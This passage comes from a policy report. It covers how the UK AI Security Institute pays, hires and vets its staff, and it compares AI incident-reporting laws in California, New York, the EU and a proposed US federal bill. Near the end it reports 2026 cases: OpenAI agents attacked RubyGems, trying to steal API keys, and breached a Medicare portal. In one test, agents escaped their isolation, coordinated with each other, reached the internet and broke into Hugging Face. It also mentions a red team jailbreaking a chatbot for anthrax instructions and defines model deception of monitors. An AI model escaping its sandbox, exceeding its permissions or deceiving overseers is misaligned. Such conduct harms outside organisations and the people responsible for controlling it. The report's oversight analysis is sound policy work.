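| Level | Total | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 |
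| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance lets the government pay specialists more without raising the salary of every official at the same grade. It also costs less than an equivalent rise in base pay, because the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to base pay. For someone at level 7, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, but it would be about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000.

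The £145,000 ceiling on total pay seems to have stayed fixed while other pay rose. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* reproduces what appears to be an older AISI advert, which lists the same total for level 7 but a base of £68,770. The allowance fell by as much as the base rose.

AISI pays well by public-sector standards. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in its defence and national security team, working on a government-backed AI security programme, at £45,505 to £51,465. Pay at AISI's lowest technical level starts about a quarter above the top of that range. Developers pay far more than either institute, and The Star reports that many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars.

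The government went well beyond the pay scale for the AI Security Institute's scientific leader. The institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000, while the director, an equal co-leader responsible for policy, national security and operations, would get £100,000 to £162,500. Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* shows that even the director general overseeing the institute, with 500 staff, would earn £174,000, much less than the research chief. Governments usually dislike paying people more than their bosses, but a rule against it would have kept the research chief's offer below that figure.

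Other countries may have to make similar exceptions. The Decoder reports that Bitkom wants DE-AISI to pay salaries outside the normal public scales.

Higher pay would not stop people from leaving, because the companies that pay most also lose staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that four co-founders left the well-funded start-up Thinking Machines within a year, and that Google lost the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI in one month. A public body can offer reasons to stay that a company cannot match. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. It also warns AISI against overstretching those staff, for example by becoming a research funder.

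### Hiring quickly

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI avoided the delay this causes. The people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can approve exceptions for urgent needs. Under its "Class Approvals" pilot, which began in 2024, AISI could appoint a small number of people without open competition, within agreed limits on the type of role and how it assessed them.

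The danger is that managers will hire their friends, so AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on how it used the approvals. The commission also publishes the more senior appointments. It later let AISI make more of these appointments and offered the arrangement to other organisations. *Reflections on AISI* (2026), by Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, reports that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased because good results earned the institute more freedom.

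Appointments made this way are usually temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing with a 24-month term. Fixed terms suit engineers who see the work as a government "tour of duty", as some of them call it, and who arrive with up-to-date knowledge of current models. But they take their experience with them when they leave. If all of AISI's 100 or so technical staff had 24-month terms, it would have to replace about 50 of them a year. It makes more sense to use fixed terms for some of the machine-learning engineers and to keep permanent staff for containment, test methods and incident records, where institutional memory helps most.

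Secondments, in which another employer lends staff, can supply people even faster. A secondee from a security agency already has a clearance, and one from a university can return to a permanent post afterwards. In 2024, DSIT's *Response* to questions about its appointments referred to significant numbers of secondees and fixed-term technical hires, including short-term appointments at what is now AISI. A secondee from a developer would know the most about getting the best performance from a model, but would later return to a company whose models the body judges. Such a person could teach elicitation methods without seeing other developers' confidential results or taking part in decisions about their employer's models.

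Contractors are most useful for large, well-defined jobs, such as the simulated network that SpecterOps helped AISI build. The regulator still needs employees who can tell whether the contractor did the job properly. Many testing firms also work for the developers, so contracts should require them to disclose their other clients.

Expert panels can provide judgement but not much labour. A biologist who attends four meetings a year can help decide how much assistance from a model is too much, but won't be available to supervise a laboratory study. AISI has an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio, and the AI Office has its scientific panel. Both are sensible ways to consult people who would not take a government job.

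### Clearances

Security vetting can undo the benefit of quick hiring. Most of AISI's technical jobs require only a basic check before someone starts, though AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for counter-terrorist clearance. The strategic awareness post required the next level, Security Check, which requires at least two years of UK residence. AISI's *Research Scientist* advert for chemical and biological work required Developed Vetting, which is stricter still, and made continued employment depend on keeping it.

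An engineer who has just moved from San Francisco would have to wait two years for the Security Check, which is as long as the head of testing's full term. AISI can avoid this problem in some posts because it is allowed to hire people of any nationality. A 25-year-old American leads its red team, the group that attacks models' safeguards. The advert for the research chief also offered foreigners another route to the job, but warned that it would take longer.

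A regulator could keep most of its work unclassified and give classified work to a separate, cleared team. That team would be small and probably short of biologists, because few people have both the right scientific background and the residence history needed for clearance. CAISSI and other bodies that do classified testing could start vetting likely recruits before a vacancy arises.

### Moves to and from developers

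AISI's leaders have mostly come from the organisations that know frontier models best. Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer until recently, previously led a governance team at OpenAI. Many of the technical staff have similar backgrounds, and the institute could hardly have become competent so quickly without their experience.

Several of its senior posts changed hands in 2026. The institute advertised both of its top jobs in June. Irving decided to leave for family reasons and start a nonprofit research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, while continuing to advise AISI. In September Leung became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete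 and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI kept working through these changes and still has access to two of the people who left their posts. CAISSI, by contrast, lost two directors within months and still has an acting director.

More turnover is likely. In the job adverts, candidates for director were asked to stay for at least three years but candidates for research chief for only one, and neither commitment is binding.

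People who move between a developer and the body that tests its models may have a financial interest in the results. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, which he called an expensive choice. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026. US federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Requiring every recruit to sell shares in developers is the cleanest protection, but it will put off some of the most qualified candidates. A body might let a junior engineer put the shares in a blind trust, or keep the engineer away from that company's models, but someone who decides what the body publishes about every developer should have to sell.

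Matt Clifford's case shows how hard it is to manage a conflict of interest by keeping someone out of particular decisions. Clifford had chaired ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, since its founding, and had also helped set up the taskforce that became AISI. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and at first intended to remain ARIA's chair. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers whether any conflict would be too significant to manage through recusal. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so Clifford would have had to stay out of a large part of the agency's work. He gave up the ARIA post, although The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that nobody alleged wrongdoing and that both organisations said the barrier between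 his roles had held.

The prospect of a job at a developer can influence a tester long before anyone makes an offer. A ban on joining a developer after leaving the body would address this. ARI, for example, would restrict examiners from moving to the companies they examine. A long ban is harder to justify for someone on a 24-month term, who would give up two years of company pay and then have to wait before joining a developer. A shorter ban on lobbying and on any work on models the person tested would deter fewer candidates. The body could also publish how many of its staff leave for each developer, so that outsiders would notice if one company hired a suspicious number.

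Staff also bring assumptions with them, which none of these rules addresses. When Irving left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on a narrow outlook inside the labs. A testing team made up entirely of former developers could share that outlook even if none of them had a financial interest in the results. Recruiting some people from universities, security agencies and public health would help.

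### How many people 12 releases would take

Suppose that developers release 12 frontier models a year and that a body tests each one in four domains, such as hacking, biology, safeguards and misaligned behaviour. Three testers in each domain work on each model for four weeks.

12 releases × 4 domains × 3 testers × 4 weeks = 576 person-weeks

If each person works 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, the work takes just over 13 full-time staff. Twelve releases a year is realistic. According to DSIT's accounts, AISI has tested more than 30 models, or roughly a dozen a year since it opened.

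Thirteen people could test only one model at a time, however, because testing each one takes 12. Testing three at once would take 36. If release dates were random, two or more tests would overlap about 24% of the time and three or more about 7%, or three to four weeks a year. The real figures are probably higher, since developers often rush to release models in response to a rival's.

The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. It could evaluate three models at once only if all 36 were testers and nine of them were qualified to test for biological risks. Specialists can't easily fill in for one another, so a body with enough testers overall may still have too few in one domain.

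A staff of 36 would spend about 36% of its time testing new releases. It would need much of the remaining time to build new tests and repeat old ones, so hiring enough people for the busiest month would waste less money than it seems to.

Incident reports add to the total. Suppose the body receives 500 a year and wants someone on duty at all hours, in case an agent attacks other companies overnight. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,736 hours a year, or just over five full-time staff, who could also read and sort the reports during quiet shifts. If one report in 20 leads to a three-week investigation by two people, the 25 investigations take another 150 person-weeks.

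| Work | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing 12 releases | 576 | 13.1 |
| Duty desk, including first reading of reports | 233 | 5.3 |
| 25 investigations | 150 | 3.4 |
| Total | 959 | 21.8 |

Each person paid at the middle of AISI's level 5 range would cost about £128,000 a year in pay and pension contributions. The 22 people in the table would therefore cost about £2.8 million a year, a small part of AISI's budget. Employing 36 testers would cost £4.6 million a year (about $6.1 million). CAISI could afford that, but would have less than $4 million left for everything else, including managers, buildings and computing.

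The example leaves out the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test, as well as the time spent retesting models after release, maintaining sandboxes, negotiating access and training new staff. The example also assumes that every post is filled. A recruit who needs three months to become useful and leaves after 24 is productive for only seven-eighths of that time, and allowing for this alone would raise the number of testers from 13 to 15.

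Computing costs are also missing. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Four weeks may also soon be too short. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of this trend. At that rate, tasks become more than five times longer in a year. Someone must write each longer task, check that it is possible, and estimate how long it would take a skilled person. A body that kept the same 13 testers would gradually fall behind even if the number of releases stayed the same.

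### How far AI tools can replace testers

AI tools already do much of the repetitive work. AISI's red team used a custom algorithm to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The algorithm sent thousands of questions and prompts, more than four people could easily have typed, until the chatbot complied. Models can also write test code, mark answers and search long transcripts for signs of cheating.

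If work of this kind takes up two of each tester's four weeks and AI tools cut it by 80%, each test would take 2.4 weeks, and the average workload would fall from 13 full-time staff to about eight. Testing three models at once would still require 36 people, because each model would still need 12 testers. With random release dates, three or more tests would overlap about 2% of the time instead of 7%. AI tools would therefore shorten queues more than they would reduce the number of specialists the body must be able to call on.

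The work in the remaining 2.4 weeks is harder to automate because someone must decide whether a failed test reflects the model's limits or poor elicitation, whether a biological procedure was a fair substitute for the dangerous one, and what to tell a minister. A tool can suggest answers, but a developer that disputes the result will want to question a person who understands how the testers reached it.

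Testers will often have to use AI tools made by the companies they are testing, since those companies have the best models. A model used to test another model from the same developer might miss the same weaknesses the developer missed. Checking the results with a rival company's model, or with an open-weight model that the regulator runs on its own computers, would reduce this risk.

The body should also pay for its tools. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is due to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such credits may be a good deal for a research laboratory, but they would risk the independence of a body that judges those companies' models. The companies could end the credits after a result they disliked, leaving the body's testers without tools they relied on.

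## What reporting laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines an incident so narrowly that a team able to handle 500 reports a year might have little to do in the state. New York's RAISE Act, a counterpart to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, would create a national reporting duty. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires incident reporting, and a code of practice fills in the details.

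| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Article 55 and code of practice (EU) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general can opt in |
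| Reportable event | "Critical safety incident", which usually requires death or injury | Close to California's | "Serious incident", which covers several kinds of harm | "Critical safety incident", with fewer injury requirements |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
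| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary | Close to California's | AI Act's confidentiality rules | Access only for staff who need it; yearly anonymised summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
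| Official follow-up | Must review reports; no duty to investigate | Close to California's | Can demand documents and evaluate the model | Must review reports; can order an outside assessment of the largest developers |

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for developers' staff, describes the RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires faster reporting and more detailed safety frameworks.

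### What counts as an incident

Under SB 53, any of these events is a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

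The threshold for a catastrophic risk, as in the FRONTIER Act, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

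That last condition leaves a large gap. If criminals direct a model through a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage, a human has overseen the attack, and helping with a cyberattack is not on SB 53's list of forbidden assistance. The House of Representatives bill adds cyber weapons to that list. It also drops the requirement that someone be hurt before stolen weights or loss of control must be reported.

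The EU starts from the harm instead of the model's role. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

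The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights.

The definitions give quite different results when applied to the same hypothetical events.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Within 72 hours | Within 5 days |
| One person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | Not reportable | Not reportable | Within 10 days |
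| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but no harm follows | Within 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Not a serious incident, though the developer may have to update its safety documents |
| A permission check stops an agent from deleting a hospital's records | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless it counts as loss of control | Not a serious incident |

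The EU definition covers the most kinds of harm. The FRONTIER Act would be better at catching danger before anyone is hurt if regulators explain "loss of control", which the bill's list of definitions leaves out. The term might cover an agent that ignores one instruction, or only an agent that nobody can stop.

### Harm that has not happened yet

SB 53's injury requirement also weakens its 24-hour rule. The rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. If a developer learns that thieves have stolen a model and plan to use it to attack a hospital, SB 53 does not require a report until the first injury. The FRONTIER Act's 24-hour rule would provide early warning because the theft itself is an incident under that act.

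When the reporting period starts matters almost as much as how long it lasts. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and a cautious lawyer might argue that a company hasn't discovered an incident until it finishes its own investigation. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California could adopt that wording and keep its 15-day deadline. It already lets developers amend a report later, so they lose little by reporting early.

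The EU code sets its deadlines by type of harm. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A death probably gets more time than an outage because connecting it to a model can take a while, whereas an outage may still be spreading. The developer must then report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures.

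The code binds only developers that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta has not signed, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Article 55 still requires Meta to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but that phrase sets no fixed deadline, so the company and the AI Office could disagree about whether a report is late.

### Testing and internal use

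Accidents during testing or internal use can be reportable in California. SB 53 requires the developer to state whether an incident involved internal use, and only the law's deception clause has an exception for tests. A developer need not report that a model deceived its monitors in a test designed to see whether it would, but the exception does not apply if the deception appears in a test of something else, such as coding ability.

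This distinction is sensible because a test designed to find deception has worked if the model deceives, while deception in an unrelated test is a surprise. But the developer chooses how to describe each test's purpose, and a broad description such as "a general safety evaluation" might cover almost anything the model does. A regulator should therefore ask for the test plan and check that the developer wrote it before the test.

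Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous internal model before anything goes wrong, but they rely on the developer's own assessment.

EU coverage is less certain before release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An accident with an unreleased model may therefore fall outside Article 55, even if it harms someone else's computers.

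### Whether the model caused the harm

SB 53 uses several tests of causation. A theft of weights must "result in" death or injury to count, while a catastrophic risk requires the model to "materially contribute" to the harm. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

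These limits keep developers from having to report every crime in which someone used a chatbot as a search engine. They also require developers to know things they may be unable to find out. Suppose thieves run a stolen model on their own servers and use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer knows about the theft and the hospital knows about the death, but perhaps only the thieves know the two are connected, in which case the developer can't report that its model was involved in the death.

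The EU's "directly or indirectly" test is easier to satisfy, but can be hard to apply when a model was one of many influences on someone's decision. A loose test is acceptable in a reporting law because a report is not an admission of fault, and officials can discard it if the harm turns out to have another cause. With a strict test, they might never learn of some harms that a model did cause. Courts should apply a stricter test when they decide who pays for the damage.

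SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count catastrophic harm only from a "single incident". If 40 unsupervised agents running the same model each cause $50 million in damage, the total is $2 billion, but no single case comes near the $1 billion threshold. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither law adds together related incidents that are individually too small to report (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Some financial rules on operational resilience already require firms to group their incidents to look for common root causes.

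### Near misses

None of the four texts imposes a firm duty to report near misses as such. SB 53's deception clause comes closest because it applies even when no harm occurs, but it covers only one kind of behaviour.

The EU code defines near misses but leaves developers much of the decision about which ones matter. According to Schwab and colleagues, a near miss matters if it gives the developer reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The developer would then update its safety framework or its report on the model, which is how the AI Office would learn of the near miss. Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers both see the safety problems and decide whether to report them.

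Under South Korea's voluntary guidance, financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that risks becoming systemic has occurred or may occur. The guidance sets no penalty for companies that don't.

Agents make mistakes all the time and permission checks stop most of them, so a developer that had to report every near miss could have thousands to report each day. A law could instead require individual reports for only a few kinds, such as when an agent gets outside its sandbox or someone gains access to the weights but fails to copy them. Developers could send statistics on the rest.

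### Choosing who receives the reports

California chose an office that deals with wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. Its warning centre has staff on duty at all hours to alert every level of government, according to a California Senate (2023) briefing on wildfire oversight. Under *Cal. Gov. Code § 8589.7*, the office must also immediately inform other agencies when someone reports a spill of hazardous material. That experience would be useful if a model helped someone release a pathogen, because the office already knows whom to call.

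SB 53 makes little use of these strengths. It allows the office to pass on reports of AI incidents but doesn't require it to. When death or serious injury is imminent, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but this could be the local police rather than the office. The warning centre might not hear of the incident until the ordinary report arrives, up to two weeks later. The state should require developers to copy the office into every urgent report.

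The office has little experience judging AI models, though it has started to acquire that expertise. Michael Chen, who worked on a Carnegie Endowment report about SB 53, has since joined it. The law gives the office no power of its own to demand logs or question engineers. If a report says that a model deceived its developer, the office must review the report but cannot make the developer let it examine the model.

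New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Its examiners are used to reading confidential company records, and it already receives reports of cyberattacks from the firms it licenses. Many of those firms use AI models, so the department could hear about a failure from a bank as well as from the developer. But it is not an emergency service, and it has no obvious source of biologists or people who know how to elicit a model's abilities.

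Schwab and colleagues explain why financial supervisors can be effective even when their rules are weak. Firms are already on the supervisor's register, and a firm that ignores its guidance can expect questions at the next meeting. New York's department has such a relationship with banks but will have to build one with AI developers. The department should also not reuse definitions written for finance. An AI incident might involve no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, and so might not trigger any of the reports financial firms already make.

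The EU's AI Office can do the most with a report, because it can compare the report with the developer's safety documents and use its enforcement powers to follow up. But people tell less to a body that can punish them, a problem familiar from aviation. The office's 36-person evaluation unit is also much too small to run an emergency desk alongside its other work.

The FRONTIER Act would similarly combine the roles of recipient and supervisor. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could make a very large developer obtain a fresh assessment from a licensed private verifier. The government would get an outside opinion without needing its own investigators, although the verifier might be the same firm that had approved the developer's practices before the incident.

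No recipient has every skill the job needs, which strengthens the case for a single reporting desk that forwards reports. An emergency office could run that desk well if the law required it to send each report to a technical institute and a regulator, and if the institute's experts were on call.

The White House has begun to create another federal recipient for incident reports without waiting for Congress. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

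This process could affect California because SB 53 lets the emergency office accept compliance with federal rules or guidance that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, even if they don't require developers to report to the state. A developer could then satisfy California law by reporting only to the federal government, and California would depend on federal officials to learn of incidents.

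### Enforcing the duty

SB 53's penalties are small for large developers. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most 0.005% of it for hiding an incident, compared with up to 3% of turnover in the EU. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. This exemption may cover some powerful models, because a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it has much revenue. The FRONTIER Act would penalise every frontier developer and count each day separately, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million.

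Even a large fine has little effect if nobody discovers the omission. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who manage catastrophic risk if they report serious dangers or violations. Its whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the rules for developers do, and includes stolen weights that lead to property damage. The legislature could apply this definition to developers as well.

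California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the emergency office's first annual report on incidents as due on 1 January 2027. The report will give the public its first official account of the incidents, in combined and anonymised form. If it contains only a few, officials should ask whether developers had few accidents or the definition of an incident excluded most of them.

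### Two surveys of national rules

Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Eight did not require anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. French and German national law had no such requirement either, but EU law applies directly in both countries.

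The researchers read legislation, regulations and official guidance published by 30 July 2026. They counted provisions that require or recommend reporting when harm meets the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which is close to the EU's definition. Near misses did not count. They recorded a jurisdiction as having no reporting duty only after completing a standard search and asking an outside expert whether they had missed anything.

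The other 12 are less prepared than the figure of eight suggests, because the study counted recommendations and unpassed bills. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the study, 19 specified no consequence for failing to report. Only three gave both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third covers the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no model provider in the sample had a binding duty to report. The study did not cover the United States or China, so it did not count SB 53.

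The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It found that around a quarter of them had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

To reach that level, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a formal duty to report them, and public records showing that officials had handled a specific incident since 2024. The survey asked about near misses separately, and a country could reach the level without covering them, so the result does not show that a quarter of the countries share near misses. It provides some evidence of practice, which the study of 20 jurisdictions did not try to measure. The researchers counted EU law for member states, and they also counted state laws. They recorded "no" whenever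 they could not find public evidence, so they may have missed arrangements that countries do not publish.

Both surveys show that few countries have a working system, but their percentages are not comparable. A country with only voluntary guidance could count as having a reporting provision in one survey and fall well short of stable arrangements in the other.

### Sorting the reports

California also has to decide which reports to deal with first. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists this triage among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

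SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. An official could not tell from these whether the danger was continuing or whether other companies' models had the same weakness, and both should determine how quickly someone acts. The form should include questions about both, and about the exact version of the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary add such questions by regulation.

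Reports from the public need a separate queue. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review reports from anyone else. Some filtering is reasonable because many public reports will be complaints about ordinary errors. But a customer may be the only person willing to report an incident the developer has kept quiet about, and quickly comparing public reports with the developer's own would help find those cases.

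### Deployers and open models

All four texts place the reporting duty on the company that built the model and none on the hospital, bank or software company that deploys it, although the deployer will often see the harm first. The EU code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to tell the companies and people who use their models how to report incidents.

The arrangement works worst for models whose weights are public. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, argues that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between devices) that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer would have logs of such an attack,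 and the models behind it might have been trained with too little computation for the laws to cover them. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and the legislature acknowledged that such models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Many could browse the web or control a computer. An incident may result from permissions that a deployer gave an agent without the model developer's involvement or knowledge.

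Extending the reporting duty to every business that uses AI would be expensive, as CISA's estimates for cyber reporting suggest, and would produce many reports of little value. Lawmakers could limit the duty to organisations that let agents act on critical systems or on other people's computers, and to cloud companies that run open models for large numbers of customers. This would not cover people who run downloaded models at home. To learn about incidents involving them, the regulator would have to rely on victims, security researchers and the agencies that already receive reports of cyberattacks, all of whom would need to record whether an AI model was involved.

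## How the 2026 incidents reached governments

In 2026, AI agents broke into or disrupted the systems of several outside organisations, and reporting laws had their first real cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and developers' announcements. Several jurisdictions already required incident reporting, so the brief concludes that their requirements have important gaps.

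| Incident | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When an authority heard | Duty to report | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | RubyGems' security team | Unclear; OpenAI was investigating by 15 September | No report known | None clearly applied | Three outside researchers, then OpenAI |
| German wiki, May | Outside researchers | Unclear; OpenAI had confirmed it by 12 September | OpenAI filed a report with the EU | Unclear | Outside researchers |
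| Medicare portal, June | Unclear | Unclear | September (Australian government) | None known | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | US authorities within days; the EU by mid-September at the latest | Probably the EU AI Act; not SB 53, according to California | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research; California's attorney general |
| Anthropic's four breaches | Unclear | Unclear; it disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September | Unclear; the European Commission later asked questions | Not SB 53; unclear in the EU | Anthropic |

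### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems distributes add-on code for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May its security team announced a major attack involving hundreds of packages and stopped new users from signing up. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was behind it.

Four months later, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and a language model seemed to have written the code. The packages also fetched files in much the same way as agents that had taken over disused wikis, and OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. The resemblance to the wiki case is the best evidence, since anyone can put "oai" in a package name.

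Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that there were 2,000 packages, and that OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign. If so, the case is more worrying in one respect, because the agents caused the trouble without being asked to hack. Many of the packages collected public documents from British government websites. Some also tried to steal API keys, the credentials that let software log in to a service, but it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

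According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after the later incidents gave it reason to look, or it found the attack and did not disclose it. A reporting duty would help only in the second case. By 15 September, OpenAI was looking into the researchers' findings (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

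OpenAI reported the wiki case to the EU, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the company was meeting. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the deadlines in the EU's code of practice obviously applied.

### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

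The right remedy for the three-month delay depends on when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, a legal deadline would have made it tell the Australian government much sooner. If it learned only in September, a deadline would not have helped, because the problem was that the company couldn't see what its agents were doing.

### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several models could hack, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

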